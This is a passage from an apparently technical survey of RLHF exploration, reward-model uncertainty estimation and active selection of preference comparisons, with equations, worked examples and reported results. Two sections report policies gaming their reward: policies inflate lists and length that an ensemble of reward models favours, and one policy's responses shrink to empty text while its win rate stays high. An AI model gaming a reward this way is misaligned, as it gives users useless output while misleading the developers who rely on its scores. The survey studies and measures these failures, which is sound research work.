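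Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind some related bonuses. These bonuses train the reward model to make $\beta\log Z(x)$ large. But adding the same constant to every response's reward raises that value without changing any comparison or the resulting policy, so the bonus produces no exploration. XPO's term avoids this problem because it depends on the gap between $\beta\log Z(x)$ and the reference responses' rewards, which a constant doesn't affect. Li and colleagues therefore count it as a valid special case of their more general bonus.

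Their experiments were less favourable to XPO. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, XPO's win rate against the starting model was 79.7% with Mistral and 72.4% with Llama-3-8B, while DPO's was 78.4% and 73.1%. The best versions of their own bonus reached 81.0% and 75.0%. Those policies wrote more responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability, but their text was hardly more varied than DPO's. The share of distinct two-word sequences in their samples was 0.269 to 0.274, compared with 0.270 for DPO.

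Exploration should help more when good responses are rare. Li and colleagues tested this with 12,000 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed to solve in two attempts, then measured how often at least one of sixteen attempts was correct. On AIME 2025, DPO scored 23.2% and the three versions of the bonus scored 28.2% to 29.5%. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, DPO scored 57.8% and the bonus versions scored 64.6% to 65.8%. These gains are larger than those on chat. However, the training problems were only moderately hard to explore, since a model that solves a problem 30% of the time still fails twice in a row 49% of the time. Every training pair also contained a correct response, so one had already been found for each problem used in training.

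*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bases the exploration bonus on how uncertain the reward gap between two responses still is, given the comparisons collected so far. XPO's bonus, by contrast, pushes the model away from the reference policy's responses in the same way even when the data has already shown the alternatives to be bad.

#### Judging rare responses

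A policy that explores needs a reward model that can accurately score the new responses it produces. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) drew many samples from the same model on mathematics problems and looked at how often each answer occurred. This measures rarity among the policy's samples, not in the reward model's training data. For most problems, the wrong response with the highest reward had a final answer that appeared fewer than five times. As the number of samples grew, selection by reward also replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than a majority vote did.

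The first result should be compared with a baseline of wrong responses picked at random. These would often have rare answers too, because there are often many different wrong answers, each of them rare. The second result is harder to dismiss. Reward-based selection also got worse when a higher sampling temperature produced more unusual responses.

The team's remedy adds up the scores of all the responses that reach the same final answer, so one high score can't make a rare answer win. A method that included this step reached 76% accuracy on the MATH benchmark with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 61% for choosing the single highest-scoring response and 73% for the best alternative search method. But the rule would also reject a correct answer that the model had found only once, even though exploration is meant to find such answers.

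### What the starting model allows

XPO's guarantee is stated in terms of the number of labels. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also considers how many responses an algorithm has to draw from a model. Its coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response relative to the reference policy. If the best policy writes $y_3$ half the time and the reference policy writes it once in a million times, the coefficient is 500,000.

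They prove that an algorithm needs coverage to keep computation low, though it can use few labels without it. In the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about as many samples as the coverage coefficient, up to a ceiling that depends on $\beta$, unless it labels a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. An exploration bonus encourages the algorithm to look for that response but doesn't show where it is. The algorithm can draw from the reference policy until the response turns up, or search through possible settings of the model's weights, which takes time exponential in the number of weights.

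Sampling more responses can still reduce the number of labels needed. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the reference policy but requests labels only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that the labelled pairs don't yet cover. The number of labels therefore stays modest no matter how many responses it draws. After training, producing each answer from the final policy also takes roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient. Methods that change only the training objective, such as XPO, avoid this extra sampling, but Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can be efficient in both labels and computing time on every problem, even when the starting model has good coverage.

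These results apply to the hardest cases for the simplified type of language model that Kim and colleagues analysed. A real model may generalise from responses it has seen to the one it needs. Foster and colleagues note evidence that pretrained models already cover good answers to many tasks of interest.

Exploring one token at a time can reduce the computation. Suppose a good answer requires six unusual tokens, each with a probability of one in ten. The whole answer appears once in a million samples, but the right token at each step appears about once in ten. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about the form of the best policy, the computation needed can depend on coverage of single tokens instead of whole responses. If the starting model almost never produces one of the required tokens, the answer has to come from another source, such as a stronger model or a person.

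## Estimating what the model does not know

People and stronger models can supply missing answers and judgements, but their time is expensive. To use it well, a developer needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of the model's uncertainty that more data would remove. Most available estimates are also affected by other factors.

### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible responses:

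$$H(x) = -\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log \pi(y\mid x).$$

The average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over a few samples estimates this sum. Estimating entropy this way takes very little extra compute, since the policy already computes those probabilities when it generates text.

A policy that chooses evenly among 1,000 names for a cat has an entropy of 6.9 nats. A policy that gives one wrong answer to a medical question 99% of the time, and a single other answer the rest of the time, has an entropy of 0.06 nats. Sending the highest-entropy prompts to annotators would therefore prioritize the cat question over the medical one, where the policy is usually wrong. Different wordings also count as different responses, so a policy that always gives the same answer but varies its phrasing can have high entropy.

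Entropy depends on $\beta$ too. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and the reward model scores one half a point higher. With this same reward model, the best policy under the reward-minus-KL objective has an entropy of 0.66 at $\beta=1$ and 0.04 at $\beta=0.1$.

The policy's uncertainty about what to write differs from the reward model's uncertainty about what people prefer. In this invented example, four well-trained reward models predict the chance that people prefer the first of two responses, and one kind of uncertainty is high where the other is low.

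| Prompt | Policy entropy | Reward models' predictions | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a name for my cat | 6.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Can I take these two rare drugs together? | 0.06 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.16 |

A label would resolve the reward models' disagreement on the drug question but add almost nothing for the cat names.

### The margin of DPO's implicit reward

A DPO policy scores responses implicitly, so the gap between two of its scores can serve as a measure of confidence:

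$$m(x,y_1,y_2)=\beta\,\big|g_\theta(y_1)-g_\theta(y_2)\big|.$$

This requires running both responses through the policy and the reference policy, but no extra training.

A small margin may mean that two responses are equally good or that the model has not learned which is better. The margin between two equally good metaphors should stay near zero however long training lasts, but every pair has a margin of zero before training begins. A large margin can also mislead. If the policy has learned to favour length, a long wrong answer may score several points higher than a short correct one, and a search for small margins would miss that pair.

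Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried the equivalent rule with a separate reward model, selecting pairs whose predicted preference was closest to one half. The rule did no better than random selection. They suspect it favoured pairs on which people's choices are inconsistent. This aleatoric uncertainty varied a lot between the pairs of summaries in their data, and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

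Dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's internal units, can provide more information than the margin alone. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, includes a version for DPO that applies 20 random dropout patterns just before the policy's output layer, computes the implicit reward under each, and uses the standard deviation of those rewards as the uncertainty. The margin should stay small under every pattern if the model has learned that two responses are about equally good, but it may vary if the model hasn't learned how they compare. However, all 20 patterns modify the same trained network, so they can share its errors.

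### Disagreement within an ensemble

For an ensemble of $K$ reward models with an average score of $\bar r$, the uncertainty is the spread of the scores:

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}.$$

When the data is consistent with many scoring functions, the members can settle on different ones, which makes the spread large.

The spread of raw scores can overstate disagreement, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. If one ensemble member gives two responses scores of 1 and 0 and another gives them 11 and 10, both predict a 73% preference for the first response, but the standard deviation of each response's scores is 7.1. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of each pair's scores, which keeps the scores centred near zero. Another solution is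 to measure the variance of the predicted preferences instead.

Something also has to make the ensemble members differ. Gleave and Irving gave each member a randomly initialised final layer and a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice. Training whole models separately takes a lot of memory. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models would take up roughly 90 GB, while ten output layers on one shared model took up about 9 GB.

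#### Errors that every member shares

Sharing a pretrained model saves money but makes the members of an ensemble more alike. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. For Reddit summaries, the largest versions averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

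The reward models differed much more when choosing the best of several new responses. When one model chose a response, others from the same pretraining run overrated it, while those from other runs scored it much lower. Two models from different runs disagreed on the best of sixteen responses more than half the time. An ensemble built from a single pretraining run therefore underestimates how uncertain the scores are.

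An ensemble that combined different pretraining runs also chose better summaries. Its choices beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons scored by a larger reward model, versus 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model.

Reward models in an ensemble shared some errors even when they came from different pretraining runs. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers contained lists, and the share was similar among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out more numbers. All the reward models rewarded these changes, so the disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical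 explanation, which is that averaging removes independent errors, but if the reward models share a bias, the policy converges on what their biased average rewards.

Disagreement among reward models can even shrink as responses move away from the training data. Suppose three reward models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every hundred extra words. If one response is 50 words longer than the other, as is typical in their training data, they predict that people will prefer it 61% to 63% of the time. If it is 600 words longer, far beyond anything in the data, they predict 99.5% to 99.9%. The predicted preferences are closer together even though the scores are further apart and nobody has checked whether people like such long answers.

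### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes an extra input, an index $z$, that selects one of many plausible reward functions. Changing $z$ while keeping the text the same shows how much those functions disagree. In Asghari and colleagues' design, this works as follows:

1. A shared backbone, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model without its output layer, turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, $h$.
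2. At $z=0$, a small network (a "head") turns $h$ into an ordinary reward, the point estimate.
3. For each $z$ from 1 to 100, a prior network with random weights computes $p_z(h)$. Training never changes these weights.
4. A second, trainable network computes $d_z(h)$ for the same $z$.
5. The two outputs are added to give the reward $r_z(x,y)=p_z(h)+d_z(h)$.
6. For any two responses, the uncertainty is the variance of the predicted preference over the 100 values of $z$:

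$$\mathrm{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y_1)-r_z(x,y_2)\big)\Big].$$

Each network has two hidden layers, with 256 units per layer in the priors and 1,024 in the trainable networks. Together they add less than 5% to the model's parameters. After each batch of labels, training first updates the backbone and the point estimate. It then freezes the backbone and updates the 100 trainable networks one by one.

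The random priors keep the heads' predictions different where data is lacking. The table shows an invented example with three heads, in which the numbers are differences between the scores of two responses.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar pair:** prior network | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| Trained network | −0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Predicted preference | 73% | 73% | 73% |
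| **Unfamiliar pair:** prior network | −1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Trained network | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Sum | −0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Predicted preference | 31% | 79% | 92% |

Each trained network has learned to compensate for its own prior on pairs like the familiar one, because the training data includes labels for them. The networks have not learned to do this for the unfamiliar pair, so the random differences between the priors remain in their predictions. Without the priors, all three heads would predict 60% for the unfamiliar pair, and the ensemble would look certain.

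Melikidze and colleagues' ensemble is a simpler version that keeps the backbone frozen throughout. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, a penalty keeps each head's weights near their random starting values, which also preserves some of the initial differences between the heads.

All of these heads depend on what the backbone represents. If the backbone gives nearly the same $h$ to a correct drug dose and a dangerous one, every head will give them nearly the same score, whatever its prior, and the variance will be low.

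Asghari and colleagues' examples illustrate this dependence. For a prompt asking whether a passage expressed positive or negative sentiment, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." They chose these pairs using the network's initial parameters, before it had seen any labels, so the variance reflected how differently the backbone represented the responses, not anything the heads had learned about preferences. Selecting high-variance pairs is still a sensible way to start, since comparing two versions of the same answer is uninformative.

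Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epistemic neural networks may underestimate uncertainty far from the data, as ordinary ensembles do, because they don't explicitly measure distance from it. Fixed priors should reduce this risk, but Asghari and colleagues evaluated their design by the trained policy's win rate, which doesn't directly show whether high variance predicts errors.

### Bayesian and last-layer methods

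Instead of training many heads, a developer can calculate how precisely the data determines the weights of a single linear head. If $h$ is the backbone's output for a response and $h_w$ and $h_l$ are its outputs for the two responses in a training pair, the version in *RewardUQ* is

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{h^\top H^{-1}h},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{pairs}}(h_w-h_l)(h_w-h_l)^\top.$$

As in Kim and colleagues' analysis, the result depends on how well the data covers each direction of the features. Suppose there are two features, and the responses in each of 99 training pairs differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. With $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty is 0.1 for a one-unit difference in the first feature and 1 for a one-unit difference in the second. The calculation takes one pass through the model and doesn't use the labels, so a developer can work out how much a comparison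 would reduce the uncertainty before paying for it. The estimate is misleading when the backbone gives unfamiliar text the same features as familiar text.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, try to make the estimate more sensitive to distance from the training data. Their model takes both responses as input together, which avoids arbitrary score levels. They constrain the network's layers to help keep different inputs apart in its internal representation. They then divide the predicted score gap by a factor that grows with distance from the training data. A gap of 2 gives a predicted preference of 88% when the factor is 1 and 62% when it is 4.

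*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. Held-out data is used to set the range so that it contains the true score a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. The width of the range is the measure of uncertainty. This coverage is guaranteed only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which stops being true as the policy changes. A range can also be wide because people disagree in their ratings, so a divisive answer may keep a wide range however much data the developer collects.

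### Do the estimates predict errors?

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful uncertainty estimate. A model that is 60% confident about every pair and right on 60% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which pairs it gets wrong.

Gleave and Irving found this difference in practice. Their reward models' predicted preferences were well calibrated overall. To test epistemic uncertainty separately, they trained an "oracle" on the full set of human comparisons of summaries and used it to generate labels for an ensemble. Because they knew the true preference probability for every pair, they could measure how far the ensemble's prediction was from it.

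The rank correlation between this error and the ensemble's variance was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving attributed this weak correlation to the pretrained model that the members shared, and later results from Eisenstein and colleagues supported their explanation.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tracked disagreement among reward models during reinforcement learning. As the policy changed, the reward models agreed less on how to rank its responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Ensemble disagreement therefore rises on unfamiliar text, but it missed the errors that all members shared.

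#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues trained their distance-sensitive model on human comparisons from HelpSteer2 and tested it on two reward-model benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Its average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2, and its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger language model for a second judgement improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs, so the uncertainty estimate helped find errors.

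*RewardUQ* compared four methods on RewardBench: 20 small heads, eight lightly retrained copies of the model, dropout on a DPO policy, and the Bayesian linear head. Each method gave every response a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counted as confident if the two responses' ranges didn't overlap. The main score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident errors.

The Bayesian head had the highest score in most settings, but the small heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better when that backbone had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than the methods that retrain the rest of the network. Improvements also tapered off as models got larger, which *RewardUQ* attributes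 to overconfidence in larger models.

The average gap between predicted and observed preferences was usually below 10 percentage points. The bounds on those predictions also looked well calibrated, with errors typically below 4 points. However, this calibration error penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a method that always gave a range from 0% to 100% would have no error.

An uncertainty estimate may respond to noisy labels, unfamiliar text or both, and testing each separately can show which. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) simulated both and found that two existing methods detected label noise poorly. Process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed, have a related problem. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these models consistently overestimated that chance, and that standard corrections worked poorly on competition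 problems unlike the training data.

#### Unfamiliar prompts

The evidence is weakest for unfamiliar prompts. Xu and colleagues' benchmarks changed the prompts and responses together, so the higher uncertainty may have come mainly from the responses. LeVine and colleagues changed them separately and found that the size of the rewards was a poor indicator of whether a post had been translated. They also found that the reward model's confidence in its choice, the counterpart of DPO's margin, was even worse than the size of the rewards at detecting artificially garbled text.

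A better test would leave whole types of prompt out of training, then check whether the estimate is higher for the reward model's errors on those prompts than for its correct predictions. If the estimate is higher on the omitted types overall but doesn't separate errors from correct predictions, a developer can use it to decide which kinds of prompt to collect, but not to find the comparisons the reward model gets wrong.

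## Choosing which comparisons to annotate

Choosing comparisons by uncertainty reduces the number of labels needed only if those comparisons improve the model more than the same number chosen at random. Three studies from 2026 tested this, and their results seem to conflict. One reports that a method that includes uncertainty-guided selection needed a tenth as many labels. In another, choosing the most uncertain pairs gave worse policies than choosing at random. The third found no consistent advantage for a well-known selection rule.

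Most active selection methods repeat the same loop:

1. Sample a batch of prompts, and several responses to each, from the current policy or from other models.
2. Score the candidate pairs with a selection rule.
3. Select the pairs that rank highest.
4. Have a person or an AI judge annotate them.
5. Update the reward model, the policy or both, and start again.

### Different rules, different pairs

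Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses. An ensemble of three reward models scores them, and a DPO policy also scores them using its implicit reward.

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Policy's implied score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| D | −2.3 | −1.7 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

The reward models give A and B high scores and D a low score, but their scores for C differ. The policy wrongly ranks D above A and B.

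The greatest-variance rule picks the pair whose predicted preferences vary most. The three reward models give B a 45%, 98% and 86% chance of beating C. The variance of these predictions is 0.051, the largest for any of the six pairs. A related rule, InfoMax, uses the gap between the highest and lowest plausible predictions instead of the variance, and picks the same pair.

Double Thompson sampling is meant to find the best response. It draws a random score for each response between its lowest and highest estimates, and keeps the response with the top score. It then draws again until a different response wins. C can't win, because its highest estimate is below A's lowest. A wins 70% of the draws and B wins the rest, so the rule always compares A with B.

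Two other rules favor pairs with a large difference in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the winner of one random draw with the loser of another, which gives A and D 70% of the time and B and D otherwise. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is one response's highest score minus the other's lowest. It picks B and D, with a gap of 4.6.

Another rule does not use the reward models. It keeps the prompts on which the policy has the highest entropy, then picks the pairs from those prompts whose implied scores under the policy differ most. Here, that pair is A and C.

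| Rule | Pair |
|---|---|
| Greatest variance, or InfoMax | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Usually A and D |
| Greatest optimistic gap | B and D |
| High entropy, then large margin | A and C |

A label can be much more useful for training one model than another. All three reward models already give B a 97% or 98% chance of beating D, so a label confirming it would barely change them. But the policy scores D half a point above B, so a DPO update on that label would have 62% of its maximum strength.

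### From video clips to language models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to choose comparisons for simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each reward model trained on a different random resample of these choices. All the models then predicted the winners of many new pairs, and the system sent contractors the pairs whose predictions varied most.

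If each reward model votes for a winner, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of votes for the first clip. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses this version to choose comparisons from stored data. Votes don't record how confident each model is, so two models that predict 49% and 51% split their votes just as two models that predict 1% and 99% do. In the example above, the votes split two to one both on A and B and on B and C, although the variance of the predicted probabilities is almost three times as large for B and C.

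Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse on some tasks. They wrote that a system would ideally choose comparisons by the expected value of the information each one provides. This is a stricter test than uncertainty, because a label can correct a reward model without changing the policy's behavior.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applied active selection to language models. Its best method combined double Thompson sampling with an epistemic neural network and reached high performance with far fewer queries than passive sampling. Asghari and colleagues point out that only the reward model learned from the labels, while the language model stayed fixed.

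#### Entropy and margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, introduced the combination of high entropy and large margin, which needs no separate reward model. In each round, the DPO policy generates pairs of responses to the selected prompts, GPT-4 labels the pairs with the largest margins, and the policy is retrained from its starting point on all labels so far. In sentiment and summarization tests with models of about one billion parameters, active selection raised the win rate by an average of 1 to 6%.

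It may seem odd to look for large margins, since they mean that the policy is confident in its ranking. Muldrew and colleagues argue that confident mistakes produce strong updates. Confident correct rankings, however, produce weak ones. If the margin is $m$ and the policy ranks a fraction $q$ of such pairs wrongly, the average weight of a DPO update is

$$q\,\sigma(m)+(1-q)\,\sigma(-m).$$

With a margin of 2 and an error rate of 20%, the average weight is 0.27, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no margin. A large margin gives a higher average weight only if the policy ranks more than half of these pairs wrongly. That may be true early in training, when Muldrew's team expects the rule to help most. Tang and colleagues also found in 2024 that their policies could not reliably rank their own samples. As the policy's rankings improve, however, the rule selects more and more pairs from which the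 policy can learn little more. The rule also can't distinguish between pairs in the first round, because every implied score is zero.

The entropy step is also biased, because it sums the negative log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so long answers tend to count as more uncertain. A 300-token answer averaging 0.5 nats per token totals 150 nats, while a 20-token answer averaging 1 nat per token totals only 20.

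Later papers sometimes describe the combined method differently. *CoAct* (2026) includes it as a baseline but describes its second step as keeping the pairs with the smallest margins. In the example, that would select C and D instead of A and C.

### A tenfold saving in labels

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest saving. They trained their 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy on up to 200,000 prompts. The policy generated sixteen responses to each prompt, which give 120 possible pairs, and the greatest-variance rule picked one pair for a simulator to label. The same simulator then compared the trained model with the starting model on 1,000 other prompts.

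With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The researchers also predict a 1,000-fold saving at one million labels, but this is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rates, where $n$ is the number of labels and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. According to these curves, offline training would need a billion labels to match the full method with a million. A billion is about 5,000 times as many as the experiment used.

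The prediction is sensitive to $b$. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison.

#### Online training and selection

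The full method differs from the offline version in more than how it selects comparisons, so selection alone does not explain the tenfold saving. The full method collects comparisons from the current policy, and its policy updates use the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen responses, while the offline version uses two random ones. It also adds a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every response. Without the nudge, online policies improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply.

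The online version with random selection has all of these features too, so the difference between it and the full method is the effect of selection. The full method also has a larger reward head, but the researchers found that a larger head did not help the other versions.

Asghari and colleagues say that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they give a figure only for the two combined. The savings in labels multiply, so a tenfold saving could be fivefold from online learning and twofold from exploration, or the reverse.

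### Large gaps and small gaps for DPO

Melikidze and colleagues compared selection rules on a pool of responses from thirty other models. They used each rule to choose one pair of responses for each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and Qwen 3 235B scored the responses from 1 to 5. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on each dataset. They separately trained a reward model on the same data and tested it on RewardBench 2.

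The gains in the table are in percentage points over the starting model. The DPO column averages four benchmarks: GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case comparison and pairs it with the response most likely to beat it. MaxMin has the judge score all thirty responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen, the pairing used for Olmo 3, uses no judge and labels the Qwen3 32B response as preferred over the Qwen3 0.6B response.

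| Rule | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain after DPO | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
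| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax, which selects pairs only by uncertainty, did worse than random selection for DPO. It often selected responses from small, older models because their quality was hard to predict, so even the preferred responses in its pairs were mediocre. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB are designed to minimise regret, the quality lost by not choosing the best response. They paired excellent responses with others that were almost as good. The rules that selected for large quality gaps gave much better results, as delta learning would predict.

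This ranking also holds without AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark with by far the largest gains. On average across the other three, double reversed Thompson sampling gains 8.3 points, random selection 3.6 and InfoMax 1.6.

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the two new large-gap rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, gave better policies than training on 60,000 random pairs, hence the claim that the method needs only a sixth of the annotations. The rules also did well on three other collections of prompts. They reduce the number of judgements but not the amount of generated text, because thirty models respond to each prompt, while random selection needs only two responses.

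The evidence is weaker for reward models. When the team repeated the process with five random seeds, the average reward-model gain was 27.7 points for double reversed Thompson sampling and 28.2 for DeltaUCB. Random selection gained 27.8 points in the main comparison, so their advantage in the table may be due to chance. The DPO gains also fell, to 11.4 and 10.1, but stayed well above the 4.6 for random selection.

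The best rule also depends on the training loss. With IPO and SimPO, random selection and double Thompson sampling became much more competitive on large datasets, while DeltaQwen did much worse than with DPO. The large-gap rules remained among the best under all three losses.

### Random selection in online DPO

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the rule that selects for high entropy and then large margin. The policy generated several responses to each prompt, and they used either this rule or random selection to choose which pairs a judge would label. The experiments covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each. Lee and colleagues used four policies with up to 7 billion parameters and judges that ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5. They ran each selection method three times in each setting.

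Random selection gave a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. With the three GPT-5 judges, the 7-billion-parameter policy beat its starting model 53% to 58% of the time after random selection and 49% to 52% after active selection. Many of the other differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds per cycle of selecting and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The difference matters when an AI judge responds almost immediately, but much less when people do the labelling. If a cycle produces 64 labels, the extra time is less than three seconds per label.

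#### Preventing collapse

Win rates could be misleading because some policies exploited the judge. For example, Gemma-2B's responses shrank from an average of 206 characters as it trained against Beaver, a reward model for safety. After 500 steps, all sixteen test responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%.

Oh and colleagues also measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to detect such failures. Active selection prevented some large drops for Gemma-2B, but not reliably.

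| Policy, task and judge | Change with random selection | Change with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | −9.6 points | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, general instructions, Skywork | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions, DeBERTa | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Of the 27 combinations, six lost more than nine points of average accuracy with random selection, and three did with active selection. Accuracy varied greatly between runs in these cases, which suggests that often only one of the three runs collapsed. There were too few collapses to show how much active selection reduces the risk of collapse.

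### What an optimal rule would choose

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) derives a rule for choosing which pair of responses in a fixed pool to label next. The goal is to identify the better response in every pair, with a high probability of getting all of them right, using as few labels as possible. The theory assumes that the score gap in each pair is a linear function of known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

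Standard experimental designs are meant to reduce overall uncertainty. G-optimal design minimises the width of the widest confidence interval, and D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. Neither accounts for whether the interval for the score gap between two responses includes zero. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide but the ranking is already clear, whereas with a narrow interval from −0.2 to 0.3, either response could be better.

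Zhao and Jun therefore choose the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty,

$$D(z)-|\hat g(z)|,$$

where $\hat g(z)$ is the estimated score gap for pair $z$ and $D(z)$ is half the width of its confidence interval. This is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. In the earlier example, the three reward models put the gap between B and C anywhere from −0.2 to 3.8, and the gap between A and B from −0.5 to 0.9. If we treat these ranges as confidence intervals, the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 for B and C and 0.5 for A and B. The rule therefore picks A and B, although the other interval is much wider.

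Suppose, for example, that there are 100 pairs with unrelated features, and the true gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. A rule based only on width labels all the pairs about equally often until the ranking of the hardest pair is clear. With $d$ pairs and a smallest gap of $\epsilon$, the number of labels it needs grows as $d/\epsilon^2$, which is 10,000 here. The new rule stops labelling the easy pairs once their rankings are clear, so its number of labels grows as $d+1/\epsilon^2$, which is 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

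The paper also analyses a more elaborate algorithm, which plans how to divide the labels among the pairs. The difficulty of a problem depends mainly on

$$\rho^*=\min_{\lambda}\max_z\frac{\text{uncertainty about pair } z \text{ under } \lambda}{(\text{true score gap of } z)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives and the uncertainty is a variance. The main term in the algorithm's label count is proportional to $\rho^*$, apart from logarithms. No algorithm that is reliable on every such problem can improve on $\rho^*$ by more than a constant factor, which is about 2.8 if no true gap exceeds three points. Other terms in the count may still be large.

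However, the theory counts every wrong ranking equally. In the example with 100 pairs, half of the 200 labels go to the pair with a gap of 0.1, where judges prefer the better response only 52.5% of the time. A policy loses little by choosing the worse response in that pair. The theory excludes gaps of exactly zero because no number of labels could resolve them.

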